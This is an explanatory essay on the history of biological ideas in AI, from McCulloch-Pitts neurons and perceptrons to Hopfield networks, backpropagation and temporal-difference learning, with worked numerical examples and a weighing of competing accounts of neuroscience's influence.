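# Biological ideas in artificial intelligence: their history, and why AI communities ask few biological questions

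## What counts as biological influence, and what "underrepresented" means

Artificial intelligence (AI) has drawn on the study of living things since before the field had a name. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described brain cells as simple logic devices, and their work led to neural networks, the programs that now write text, recognise images and beat champions at Go. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward, has roots in research on how animals learn. A smaller family of algorithms imitates ants and flocking birds. AI researchers today nonetheless give biology little attention. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* reports that for most computer scientists the brain "is not top of mind".

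Researchers disagree about how much AI took from biology. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues wrote in 2023 that neuroscience "has long been an essential driver" of progress in AI. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, quotes that sentence, reviews the history and concludes instead that AI researchers took loose inspiration from the brain and that most ideas travelled from AI to neuroscience. Zador commented on a draft of Gershman's paper, so they probably know each other's evidence. Much of the disagreement is about what to count as influence. The complaint that AI communities underrepresent biological questions is similarly incomplete without a standard of comparison.

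### The neuron and the formula

A neuron is a cell that receives signals on branching arms called dendrites and sends them out along a fibre called the axon. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. At a synapse, the junction between two neurons, the sending cell releases chemicals that make the receiving cell more or less likely to fire. If the receiving cell is excited enough, it fires a spike, a sharp electrical pulse that runs down its axon and releases chemicals onto the next cells. Brains learn in large part by strengthening and weakening synapses. The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that connections strengthen with use, an idea usually shortened to "neurons that fire together, wire together".

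An artificial neuron keeps the adjustable connections and little else. Its formula is

y = f(w·x + b)

where x is the list of inputs, w holds one weight for each input, w·x means "multiply each input by its weight and add the results", b is a constant called the bias, and f is a fixed function. Suppose the inputs are 1, 0.5 and 2, the weights are 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3, and the bias is −0.5. The weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the bias brings it down to 0.7. A common choice of f passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, so y = 0.7. The negative weight does the work of an inhibitory synapse: raise the second input from 0.5 to 4 and the total drops to −0.7, which f turns into an output of zero.

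Training a network adjusts its weights and biases until its outputs are close to the desired ones. If the correct output for the original inputs was 1, the neuron fell short by 0.3. A standard correction adds to each weight a small fraction of the shortfall, multiplied by the input on that connection. With a fraction of one tenth, the weights become 0.83, −0.385 and 0.36, the bias becomes −0.47, and the output rises to about 0.89. In a network of many layers, most neurons have no specified correct output. Backpropagation, the usual training method, works backwards from the final error to calculate how much each weight contributed to it.

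Neuroscientists call this unit a point neuron because it treats the whole cell as a single point, which leaves out a good deal. Hu, Glatz and Palmer (2026) point out in *Local processors* that modern AI relies on it almost exclusively.

The artificial neuron ignores timing, but a real neuron's response depends on when its inputs arrive. Some receptors on the dendrites open only when a chemical signal coincides with enough local voltage, and the surge that follows can last 50 to 100 milliseconds. The artificial neuron's output, y, is at best an average firing rate, which cannot capture the order and spacing of spikes. A rate is still a fair summary for some cells, such as a neuron in maggots that fires more the further the body stretches.

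The formula also treats dendrites as only adding their inputs. Hu and colleagues describe dendritic branches that produce their own local spikes. In human cortex, a single branch can compute "exclusive or", meaning that it responds when exactly one of two inputs is on. The artificial neuron above cannot do this, because if either input alone lifts the total above zero, both together lift it higher still.

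It is harder to say how much computation this adds. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London, in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), trained neural networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one neuron from a rat's cortex, and needed five to eight layers to do it. When they removed one type of receptor (NMDA) from the simulation, one hidden layer was enough. The five-to-eight figure has become a popular measure of how complex a neuron is, but it can't really support that use. London cautioned, in Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021), that the link between layers and complexity "is not obvious", and the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay noted that the study compares a model with a model. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, matched the same simulation with about 8,000 adjustable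 numbers, where the earlier network had used around 10 million. Their design had slowly fading memory and nonlinear mixing of inputs built in, so much of the earlier network's size came from using an ill-suited tool. The qualitative finding that the simulated neuron is more complex than a point neuron still holds, because accuracy fell sharply when Spieler and colleagues simplified the mixing, and their model needed around 20 memory units, while a point neuron has none.

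A typical neural network also leaves out the brain's variety of cell types, using one or a few kinds of unit throughout. *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023) sorts about four million mouse brain cells by gene activity into 5,322 clusters, 98% of them neuronal. The exact count depends on how finely the cells are divided, but even the atlas's coarser grouping has 315 neuronal subclasses.

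Last, the formula leaves out neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin, which spread widely through brain tissue and change how whole circuits behave over seconds to minutes. Because of them, the same wiring can respond differently in a new situation. A trained artificial neuron gives the same output for the same inputs until someone changes its weights.

Swarm intelligence takes its ideas from groups of animals rather than from nerve cells. Dorigo and Birattari (2007), in *Swarm intelligence*, define it as the study of systems of many individuals that coordinate without central control, through local interactions with each other and their surroundings. The name also covers the algorithms that engineers have modelled on ant colonies, bird flocks and fish schools.

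### Five kinds of influence

Lists of what AI took from the brain are common, but they don't agree. Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, trace max pooling, a step in image recognition that keeps only the strongest signal from each small region, to "complex cells" in the visual cortex. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* pairs the same step with lateral inhibition, in which active neurons suppress their neighbours. Both pairings are plausible, but neither shows where the engineers got the idea. *The hardware is the software* (2023) says its authors do not know whether the first users of such concepts in AI had neuroscience in mind, and allows that some of them reinvented the ideas. Such lists mix five relationships that are useful to separate.

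Engineers sometimes copy a biological mechanism. Kunihiko Fukushima based his 1980 neocognitron, the forerunner of the convolutional networks used in image recognition, on David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's recordings from the visual cortex. Showing that part of a design was copied requires an earlier biological finding, a designer who knew of it, and a match between the finding and that part. Convolutional networks, like the visual cortex, have layers of units that each respond to a small patch of the image. Their design also assumes that all the units of one type in a layer are shifted copies of each other. Gershman shows that Hubel and Wiesel's own data contradicted this assumption from the start, since real cells varied in the size and shape of the patch they responded to. The unbiological assumption was very useful because identical units can share weights, which leaves the network with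 far fewer weights to learn.

A researcher can also adopt a constraint, by ruling out methods that real neurons could not carry out. There is little evidence that brains use backpropagation, and *Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Macpherson, Churchland and colleagues, 2021) lists several learning rules proposed as more biologically plausible replacements, including feedback alignment and equilibrium propagation. A constraint is real if it makes the researcher give up a method that works. By that test, constraints are rare in mainstream AI. When Harvard founded its Kempner Institute, which works on both brains and AI, Gershman suggested limiting its computers to the power of a light bulb, which is all a brain needs, but the institute did not take up the suggestion.

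Dropout is a loose analogy. This training technique switches off randomly chosen artificial neurons so that the network does not depend on any one of them. The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* likens it to the occasional misfiring of neurons, while the magazine's essay on exclusive rights likens it to the failure of synapses. The technique is the same under either description, so neither biological fact determined any of its details. The evidence for an analogy is a designer's statement that biology prompted the idea, along with a method that would be the same if the biology were different.

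In other cases only the vocabulary remains. "Attention" in the transformer, the design behind today's language models, assigns a strength to the relationship between each pair of words in a text. According to The Transmitter, this is not what most cognitive neuroscientists mean by attention, and the arithmetic would be awkward for neurons to perform. To test whether only the vocabulary is biological, one can give the operation a neutral name and check whether anything in the method or its justification changes. Hu and colleagues, however, trace the mechanism's conceptual lineage to the biological study of attention. The test cannot refute this claim, because it examines what the operation does, while lineage depends on who had read what.

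Sometimes people notice an algorithm's resemblance to biology only after it has been developed. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed temporal-difference learning, a method that learns from the gap between successive predictions of reward, in the 1980s. The research tying it to dopamine came in the 1990s, and this order of dates is the main evidence that the method didn't come from that research. Gershman calls this pattern convergence and thinks it is valuable, because an algorithm that engineers propose is probably on a good track if neuroscientists then find signs of it in the brain. But convergence is not influence, and counting it as influence is the easiest way to exaggerate how much AI has taken from biology.

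One technique can fall under more than one heading. Sutton and Barto wrote papers on animal learning, so their method was loosely inspired by psychology, and it was later found to resemble dopamine signals. Zador's claim is easier to defend if all five relationships count as influence, because biology then appears nearly everywhere in AI. Gershman's is easier to defend if only copied mechanisms and adopted constraints count, since that leaves few examples.

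### Three baselines for "underrepresented"

A question about AI is biologically grounded if its answer depends on facts about living nervous systems or animals. "Could real neurons carry out backpropagation?" is such a question, unlike "Does a deeper network train more slowly?"

Many such questions now go under the name NeuroAI. The Transmitter's essay on the term describes two programmes, one using neural networks as models of the brain and the other using neuroscience to build better AI. It excludes routine uses of AI as a laboratory tool, such as software that tracks a mouse's movements. Fellous and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for AI informed by neuroscience. The number of papers counted as NeuroAI therefore depends on the definition.

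One baseline for judging underrepresentation is the past. *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues, 2017) said that communication and collaboration between neuroscience and AI had become "less commonplace". If biological questions once made up a larger share of AI research than they do now, they are underrepresented by this baseline. It is easy to measure, but it gives no reason to think the old share was right.

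Another baseline is the share of productive ideas that biology supplies. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Exploring the Bidirectional Relationship Between Artificial Intelligence and Neuroscience* (2024), the neuroscientist Ankit Patel said that engineers no longer need insight from neuroscience experiments to build powerful models, only more data and processing power. If he is right, biology's small share of attention is roughly proportionate to its contribution. NeuroAI researchers reply that past productivity is a poor guide to what AI now lacks. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), a later paper from the workshop that also produced the report by Fellous and colleagues, names three weaknesses that its authors think neuroscience can help with: poor handling of the physical world, learning that produces brittle systems, and heavy use of energy and data. That is a forecast, and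 under this baseline the ideas count only once they have worked.

The remaining baseline, demand, compares how many people want to ask biological questions with how many get to ask them or receive an answer. The growing number of NeuroAI workshops and academic programmes suggests that demand exists. It doesn't show that general AI communities turn these people away, since people with their own venue may not want another.

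Whether biology counts as underrepresented depends on the baseline, so people who argue about it without naming one can reach opposite verdicts and all be right. Imagine a conference that accepted 200 papers twenty years ago, 30 of them biological, and accepts 5,000 today, 150 of them biological. Biology is badly underrepresented compared with its past, because its share has fallen from 15% to 3%, even though the number of biological papers has grown fivefold. Now suppose that of 100 recent techniques in wide use, two came from biology. Compared with its share of productive ideas, biology is slightly overrepresented. For demand, the verdict depends on how demand is measured. If 3% of submissions were biological, the conference accepts biological papers at the same rate as others. A survey might still find that 10% of members would like to raise biological questions but expect no interest,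 which would be a shortfall that submission records don't show.

Different questions need different evidence. Original papers show what researchers cited and in what order ideas appeared, which helps distinguish copying from later resemblance, though researchers leave out some influences and sometimes add flattering ones. Citation counts can track biology's share over decades, but a citation may be only a courtesy. Controlled experiments that add a biological feature to an AI system, or remove one, can establish whether the feature helps now, whatever its history. Surveys and testimony are the best source on motives and unmet demand, though people explain their own fields in ways that suit them. Conference programmes and question sites record what people asked and whether anyone answered, but not the questions people decided not to ask.

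## How the study of neurons entered machine learning

Today's neural networks descend from a few papers published between 1943 and 1989. Psychiatrists, psychologists, physicists and engineers wrote them, and several wanted to explain the brain and cared little about building machines. A reader can separate each paper's facts or guesses about neurons from the mathematics that came from elsewhere.

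### Neurons as logic gates

Warren McCulloch was a neuropsychiatrist and Walter Pitts a mathematician. Abraham's *(Physio)logical Circuits* traces the origins of this unusual pairing. In *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, McCulloch and Pitts (1943) started from the physiological fact that a neuron either fires or does not. A firing neuron can therefore stand for a true statement and a silent one for a false statement, and the logic of "and", "or" and "not" can describe a group of neurons.

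Their model neuron fires when at least a fixed number of its excitatory synapses are active at the same moment and no inhibitory synapse is active. A signal takes one unit of time to cross a synapse, no other step takes time, and the wiring never changes. Suppose such a neuron has two inputs, A and B. If it needs both to fire, it computes "A and B". If either is enough, it computes "A or B". If A is enough and B is inhibitory, it computes "A and not B".

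McCulloch and Pitts proved that any network without loops can be described by a logical expression about which inputs fired and when. They also proved that for any such expression there is a network that implements it, provided the expression is false when no input fires. This condition is needed because a network at rest cannot start firing without input.

They tried the method on an illusion in which a cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but feels only cold if it stays there. In their solution, the neuron for heat fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier but not two steps earlier. The neuron for cold fires if the cold receptor fired in both of the last two steps.

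The two men knew the physiology of their day. Their opening pages give the speed of signals along an axon (from under 1 to over 150 metres per second) and the delay at a synapse (more than half a millisecond). But the paper's three references are all works on logic, so its citations don't reflect the biology in it.

McCulloch and Pitts also knew that real synapses change with learning, although their model kept connections fixed. They imitated a changed synapse with a loop of neurons that keeps firing once triggered, but warned that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". Machine learning later kept their threshold neuron and made its connections adjustable.

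### Hebb's guess and Rosenblatt's rule

Donald Hebb's *The Organization of Behavior* (1949) made changing connections the centre of a theory. Hebb wrote no formula for the idea that connections strengthen with use, but the usual modern one is

Δw = η·x·y

where Δw is the change in the connection, x is the activity of the sending cell, y that of the receiving cell, and η (eta) a small number that sets the speed of learning. The connection grows only when both cells are active.

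The idea that activity strengthens synapses was still a hypothesis when machine learning took it from biology. Experimenters did not publish a full demonstration of long-lasting strengthening until 1973. McCulloch and Pitts had already suggested a similar idea when discussing learning. They supposed that a connection that cannot at first excite the next neuron becomes a working synapse if it is active when that neuron fires.

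Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, thought logic was the wrong way to describe the brain. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) complained that the logical models needed exact wiring, whereas the wiring of real brains differs from one animal to the next and seems largely random at birth. He therefore used probability theory instead. The perceptron's assumptions about random wiring and changeable connections came from Hebb, two theorists of learning machines, and the economist Friedrich Hayek, who had also written a theory of the mind.

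Rosenblatt (1962), in *Principles of Neurodynamics*, recalled that the original aim of his work on the perceptron was to explain the experiments of Karl Lashley, who had found that memories seem to be spread across the cortex. Removing some of the perceptron's units likewise slightly weakens everything it has learned without erasing any single memory. Rosenblatt insisted that the perceptron was "first and foremost a brain model", and was annoyed by newspaper headlines about a Frankenstein monster.

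A simple perceptron has three layers. Sensory units, like the cells of a retina, send signals through fixed, usually random connections to association units, which send signals to a response unit. Only the connections to the response unit change during learning, so the part that learns is a single artificial neuron.

In the simplest version of 1958, a unit gained strength whenever it was active. The rule that made the perceptron famous, set out in the 1962 book, corrects errors instead. It is the correction that the previous section applied to a single artificial neuron. With t for the correct output, it reads

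w ← w + η(t − y)x  and  b ← b + η(t − y)

If the output is right, t − y is zero and nothing changes. If the unit should have fired and didn't, every active connection grows, and if it fired when it shouldn't have, every active connection shrinks. The rule is Hebb's formula with the error in place of the receiving cell's activity. This change makes the rule much less like physiology, because a synapse may be able to detect that its own cell has fired, but the right answer has to come from elsewhere. In Rosenblatt's design, it came from a "reinforcement control system" outside the perceptron, which could be an automatic device or a human operator.

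The rule can train a unit to compute the function OR, which is 1 when at least one of two inputs is 1. In this example, the unit outputs 1 if its sum is above zero and 0 otherwise, η is 1, and both weights and the bias start at zero.

| Pass | Inputs | Correct output | Sum | Actual output | Weights afterwards | Bias afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 0, 1 | 1 |
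| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (wrong) | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (wrong) | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (wrong) | 1, 1 | 0 |

After four corrections, both weights are 1 and the bias is 0. The unit now gets all four cases right, so the rule makes no further changes. Rosenblatt's book includes a proof that error correction always finds a solution eventually if some setting of the adjustable weights gives one. The proof is purely mathematical and does not rely on any facts about neurons.

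The perceptron also existed as hardware. The Mark I machine had 512 association units and eight response units, and it learned to identify all 26 letters of the alphabet when they appeared in a fixed position. When Rosenblatt's group tried to teach it two typefaces at once, its accuracy reached only about 85%.

### XOR and the book of 1969

The convergence theorem applies only if a solution exists. For exclusive or (XOR), the function that some dendritic branches can compute and an artificial neuron cannot, there is none. A single unit with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b would have to satisfy four conditions:

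- inputs 0, 0 give 0, so b ≤ 0
- inputs 1, 0 give 1, so w₁ + b > 0
- inputs 0, 1 give 1, so w₂ + b > 0
- inputs 1, 1 give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, or w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is zero or negative, −b is at least zero, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be above zero. This contradicts the last condition, so no weights satisfy all the conditions, and the learning rule never stops adjusting them.

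A second layer solves the problem. One unit computes OR, another computes AND, and a third fires when the first is on and the second is off. The theorems of 1943 already guaranteed that such a network exists, and Rosenblatt proved in 1962 that a perceptron with enough association units can represent any classification of its inputs. The construction uses one association unit for every possible image, so a retina of 400 points requires 2⁴⁰⁰ units, a number with 121 digits. Rosenblatt called the solution uneconomical and "of little practical value".

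In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) studied what such a machine can do when each of its association units receives only part of the image. They defined a perceptron as a device that takes a weighted vote among simple detectors, and proved that if each detector is limited, for example to a small patch of the image, the perceptron cannot tell whether a figure is all in one piece.

The proof uses a long figure in two separate parts. Changing either end joins the parts into one, but changing both ends leaves two parts again. No detector covers both ends, so changing one end adds the same amount to the vote whatever the other end looks like. Each change alone has to lift the vote over the threshold, so both together lift it further, and the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected. This is the same argument as for XOR, with the two ends as the inputs.

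Another of their theorems generalises XOR. The course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* explain that telling whether an odd number of points is lit requires at least one detector that takes input from every point in the image. With two points, this task is XOR. The theorems don't contradict Rosenblatt's, because his construction relied on units connected to the whole retina.

Minsky and Papert concluded that an animal that can see connectedness must do more than add up the signals from its receptor cells, since all the receptor cells scientists had identified by then respond to limited areas. They drew this conclusion about physiology without offering a model of the brain.

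They did not prove that networks with several adjustable layers could not learn. They gave their "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile" and said that confirming or rejecting it was an important research problem (quoted on the quotation site Quotewise). O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the remark the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. The judgment was wrong, but they had clearly labelled it as intuition.

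Many readers took the book as proof that neural networks had failed, though its theorems did not rule out further work on them. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran argues that this "official" reading owed much to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach that programs explicit rules, and to its supporters' need to justify it.

### From the cat's visual cortex to convolutional networks

In the late 1950s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel began recording from single neurons in the visual cortex of anaesthetised cats while showing them patterns of light. Uniform light had little effect, but many cells responded to a bar or edge at a particular angle in a particular place. Hubel and Wiesel named these simple cells. Other cells, which they called complex, responded to a bar at the right angle anywhere within a larger area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell receives signals from many simple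 cells that respond to the same angle.

Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, built this suggestion into the neocognitron of 1980. Its layers alternate between two kinds. Units in the first kind detect a feature at one place, like simple cells, and units in the second respond if the feature appears anywhere nearby, like complex cells. Stacking several such pairs lets the network recognise a shape that has moved or become slightly distorted.

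The neocognitron learned without a teacher, using a partly Hebbian method. The unit that responded most strongly to a pattern strengthened its active connections. The algorithm then copied the new connections to every other unit of the same type across the image, although distant cells in the cortex have no known way of copying each other's synapses. Gershman notes that the model also left out cortical cells' preferences for one eye. In Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 study, 36 cells responded to only one eye, and nine to either.

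Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories kept the small patches and the copying but trained the network with backpropagation. Their 1989 network read handwritten digits from postal codes. It had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 adjustable numbers, because many connections shared a weight. It misread about 5% of the test digits.

Stanford HAI's *The intertwined quest for understanding biological intelligence and creating artificial intelligence* (2018) traces convolution, the use of the same feature detector everywhere in the image, to retinotopy, the arrangement by which neighbouring cells in the visual cortex respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. Retinotopy is a good reason to connect each unit to a small patch of the image, but it doesn't explain why all the units should be identical. The task itself gives a reason for that, since a program that reads postal codes has to recognize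 a 7 wherever it appears.

Fukushima's neocognitron is the clearest case of copying from biology in the early history of neural networks. He knew Hubel and Wiesel's experiments, and the network's alternation of simple and complex units closely matches their proposal. The shared weights and the training method used later came from engineering.

### Hopfield's network and the physics of magnets

The physicist John Hopfield published a model of memory in 1982. Every unit in it connects to every other, and each has a state s of +1 (firing) or −1 (silent), in the notation that most textbooks now use. The network has an energy:

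E = −½ Σ wᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

The sum counts each pair of different units twice, so there is a half in front. A pair lowers the energy when its units agree and the weight between them is positive, or when they disagree and the weight is negative.

Units update one at a time. Each adds up the states of the others, multiplied by the weights, and takes the value +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. Hopfield showed that every change of state lowers the energy. The network has finitely many states, so it must eventually settle in one where no single change can lower the energy further, and these stable states are its memories.

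The network stores a pattern when each weight is set to the product of the states of the two units it joins. This is a version of Hebb's rule that also gives units in opposite states a negative weight. For the pattern (+1, −1, +1), the weight between units 1 and 2 is −1, between 1 and 3 it is +1, and between 2 and 3 it is −1. If the network starts from a damaged version, (+1, +1, +1), its energy is +1. Unit 2 receives −1 from each of the others, a total of −2, so it switches to −1. This restores the stored pattern and lowers the energy to −3. Psychologists would recognise this as recalling a whole from a part, and computer scientists call it content-addressable memory.

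Hopfield's energy function came almost unchanged from physics, where it describes a magnetic material in which each atom points up or down and influences the others. In materials called spin glasses, some pairs of atoms tend to point the same way and others tend to point opposite ways. This creates many resting states, which Hopfield used to represent memories.

The borrowing made the model less biologically realistic. The pull between two atoms is mutual, so the weight from unit 1 to unit 2 equals the weight from 2 to 1. Synapses run one way, and a return connection may have a different weight or not exist at all. The proof that the network settles depends on the two weights being equal. For example, if unit 1 copies unit 2 while unit 2 does the opposite of unit 1, the pair never settles.

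Hassabis and colleagues credit Hopfield's paper with bringing content-addressable memory from neuroscience to AI, while Gershman lists networks of this kind among the ideas that neuroscience imported from statistical mechanics. Both are right, because they describe different stages. Hopfield, a physicist, applied mathematics from statistical mechanics to the theory of the brain, and AI researchers then adopted his work. Stanford HAI adds that his network inspired the Boltzmann machine, an early step towards deep learning.

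### Backpropagation, the hard case

Backpropagation can efficiently train several layers by correcting errors, which none of these models could do. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous with a 1986 paper in *Nature*, and it still trains nearly all neural networks. It is the part of AI's success that is hardest to credit to the study of neurons.

The mathematics is the chain rule of calculus, which gives the effect of one quantity on another through the steps between them. A simple example has two artificial neurons in a row, without the biases and the function f. The first multiplies the input x by w₁, and the second multiplies the result by w₂. If x = 1, w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 2, the first neuron outputs 0.5 and the second outputs 1. If the correct output is 2, the shortfall is 1.

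The correction to w₂ is proportional to the shortfall times the signal it received, or 1 × 0.5 = 0.5. Since w₁ affects the output only through w₂, its correction is proportional to the shortfall times w₂ times x, or 1 × 2 × 1 = 2. Multiplying these values by a learning rate of 0.1 and adding them to the weights raises w₂ to 2.05 and w₁ to 0.7, which raises the output to about 1.44. A larger network repeats the same calculation layer by layer, from the output backwards.

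Engineers had used this backward calculation for other purposes. Around 1960, Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson worked out versions of it in control theory, the mathematics of steering systems such as aircraft and rockets, to find how a small adjustment early in a flight would affect the end of it. Seppo Linnainmaa published a general method for computer programs in 1970. Hassabis and colleagues cite Paul Werbos's 1974 thesis for the algorithm, and Werbos later wrote that the backward flow translated Freud's theory of the mind into mathematics. If so, his work drew on psychology, though not on any measurement of a neuron.

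Rosenblatt's 1962 book came close to modern backpropagation in a section on "back-propagating error correction". If an active association unit was pushing a response unit towards the wrong answer, the procedure would, with a certain probability, send a correction to switch it off. If an inactive unit would have helped, the procedure sometimes sent a correction to switch it on. Rosenblatt proved that this eventually finds a solution if there is one. The procedure had to involve chance because two units in identical states would otherwise receive identical corrections forever. Modern networks avoid this problem by starting from random weights.

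Rosenblatt used threshold units, whose output jumps from 0 to 1. A tiny change in a weight usually has no effect on that output, so calculus can't show how to adjust the weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams used units whose output rises along a smooth curve. This output looks a little like a firing rate, but their method needed the smoothness for mathematical reasons.

Francis Crick, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and later turned to neuroscience, objected in *Nature* in 1989 that real neurons could not work this way. An axon carries signals away from the cell, but backpropagation would require information about the error to travel quickly back along the axon from each of its synapses. Crick thought this very unlikely. The arithmetic above shows a further difficulty. The correction to w₁ contains w₂, so adjusting the earlier connection requires information about the strength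 of a later one, which in a brain would be a synapse on a different cell.

Stanford HAI describes the requirement as a local learning rule, meaning that a synapse can adjust itself using only what is physically present, such as the activity of the two cells it joins, the strength of nearby synapses, and chemicals that signal reward or error. Rosenblatt's 1962 "local information rule" was weaker, since it let a unit use the strengths of its own outgoing connections and the errors at their far ends. Backpropagation satisfies Rosenblatt's rule but not the stricter one, because it requires information from the far end of the axon, and Crick doubted that a cell could receive information from there.

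Some recent theories, which Macpherson and colleagues cite, propose that neurons approximate backpropagation. If they do, it would be a case of convergence, because in 1986 nobody had done experiments from which engineers could have learned it.

### Who is right about the history

In a 2017 review, Hassabis and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, a leading AI company, wrote that the origins of deep learning "lie directly in neuroscience". They cite McCulloch and Pitts, Hebb, Rosenblatt and the recordings from visual cortex in support. Gershman was replying to this and similar claims when he concluded that the inspiration was loose.

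Part of the gap comes from definitions. Hassabis and colleagues count psychology and cognitive science as neuroscience, which brings in Hebb's hypothesis and Rosenblatt's whole programme. They also link backpropagation to neuroscience, pointing out that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to see what the algorithm meant for understanding intelligence. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and this group cared about networks when most AI researchers did not, largely because they were interested in the mind. But that doesn't show that any knowledge of neurons went into the algorithm.

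Gershman argues that recordings from the brain don't reveal principles on their own. Scientists need a theory to know what to look for in the data, and those theories have usually come from outside biology. The early papers support this better than Gershman's essay does, because the essay skips McCulloch, Pitts and Rosenblatt for brevity. McCulloch and Pitts drew on logic, Rosenblatt on probability theory, and Hopfield on the physics of magnets.

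These cases fit less well with Gershman's other conclusion, that ideas flowed mostly from AI to neuroscience. The mathematics came from logic, probability and physics rather than AI, which did not yet exist as a field in 1943. People used that mathematics to build theories of the brain, and engineers later kept the theories because they were useful. Convolutional networks are a better example of ideas moving from AI to neuroscience, since researchers now use them as models of the visual cortex, but ideas had moved from neuroscience to AI first.

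Without any interest in brains, researchers would probably still have invented the single artificial neuron. Statisticians arrived at the same formula, a weighted sum passed through an S-shaped curve, partly through work on the effects of drug doses, and they call it logistic regression. But they did not join thousands of these units in layers and train the connections between them. McCulloch, Pitts, Rosenblatt, Fukushima and Rumelhart, who did much of the work to turn single units into networks, were all thinking about brains or minds. Hassabis and colleagues therefore have a strong case that the study of the brain gave AI neural networks and the layout of convolutional networks.

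Their case is weak for the parts that made networks work well. The error-correcting rule needs a teacher outside the network, shared weights contradict what Hubel and Wiesel recorded, and backpropagation requires something that neurons probably can't do. Gershman is right about these parts, and "loose inspiration" if anything overstates biology's influence on them. The physiology in these papers was also old by the time AI became successful. The all-or-none law, Lashley's experiments and the cat recordings that Fukushima used all date from 1965 or earlier.

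## Reward learning, replay and attention: which field had the idea first

Temporal-difference learning, experience replay and attention appear on most lists of ideas that AI took from the brain. All three are recent enough that dated papers survive for nearly every step in their development, often with the researchers' own account of what they were trying to do. The order of events differs, but none of the three came from an engineer reading a brain recording and building what it showed.

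### From animal conditioning to temporal differences

If food always follows a light, a rat learns to expect food when the light comes on. If an experimenter then adds a sound, so that food follows the light and sound together, the rat learns almost nothing about the sound. Leon Kamin discovered this effect, which psychologists call blocking, in the late 1960s. It ruled out the old idea that animals link any two events that happen close together. Animals seem to learn from surprises, and the food was no surprise because the light already predicted it.

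Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner turned this into a formula in 1972. In a simplified form, it reads

ΔV = α(λ − ΣV)

where ΔV is the change in how strongly one cue predicts the reward, α sets the speed of learning, λ is the prediction that the actual reward would justify, and ΣV adds up the predictions of all the cues present. If the light has already brought ΣV up to λ, the bracket is zero and the sound gains nothing.

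The engineers Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff published this formula first, in 1960, as a way to train an artificial neuron. It is Rosenblatt's correction, except that the error is calculated from the weighted sum instead of the unit's yes-or-no output. Rescorla and Wagner worked from animal experiments and earlier psychological models, so they seem to have found the formula independently.

Their model treats a whole trial as a single event, so it can't represent a reward that comes early or late. It also can't explain why an animal responds to a cue that has been followed only by another cue, never by food.

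Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto came to this problem through a theory about neurons. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, recalls joining a project at the University of Massachusetts in the late 1970s to assess an idea of Harry Klopf, a physiologist working for the US Air Force. Klopf thought that each neuron was a hedonist, adjusting its synapses to increase a local kind of pleasure and reduce a local kind of pain. The project's final report, Barto and Sutton (1981), *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, covers three years of work from September 1977.

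Barto and Sutton searched the older literature to see whether the idea was new. They found that AI researchers had mostly stopped studying trial-and-error learning, often without noticing. In 1948 Alan Turing had sketched a machine that learned from pleasure and pain, and in 1954 Wesley Clark and Belmont Farley had simulated a network of that kind. But Clark and Farley's next paper was about classifying patterns, and so was most of the work that followed. A pattern classifier is trained with the right answers, whereas a system that learns from reward receives only a measure of how well it did. The project therefore began with a biological question, although Klopf's answer to it was a guess that no recording supported.

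Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, so the learner needs a way to judge its progress in the meantime. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) explains the solution with a forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. Under the usual method, the forecaster waits until Saturday and compares each forecast with the weather. Under a temporal-difference (TD) method, the forecaster compares Monday's forecast with Tuesday's. If the forecast chance of rain rises from 50% on Monday to 75% on Tuesday, the forecaster immediately raises the forecast for days like Monday, whatever happens on Saturday.

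In reinforcement learning the forecast is of future reward, and the error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the reward the learner expected before a step, r is any reward it received during the step, and V(s′) is what it expects afterwards. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to V(s).
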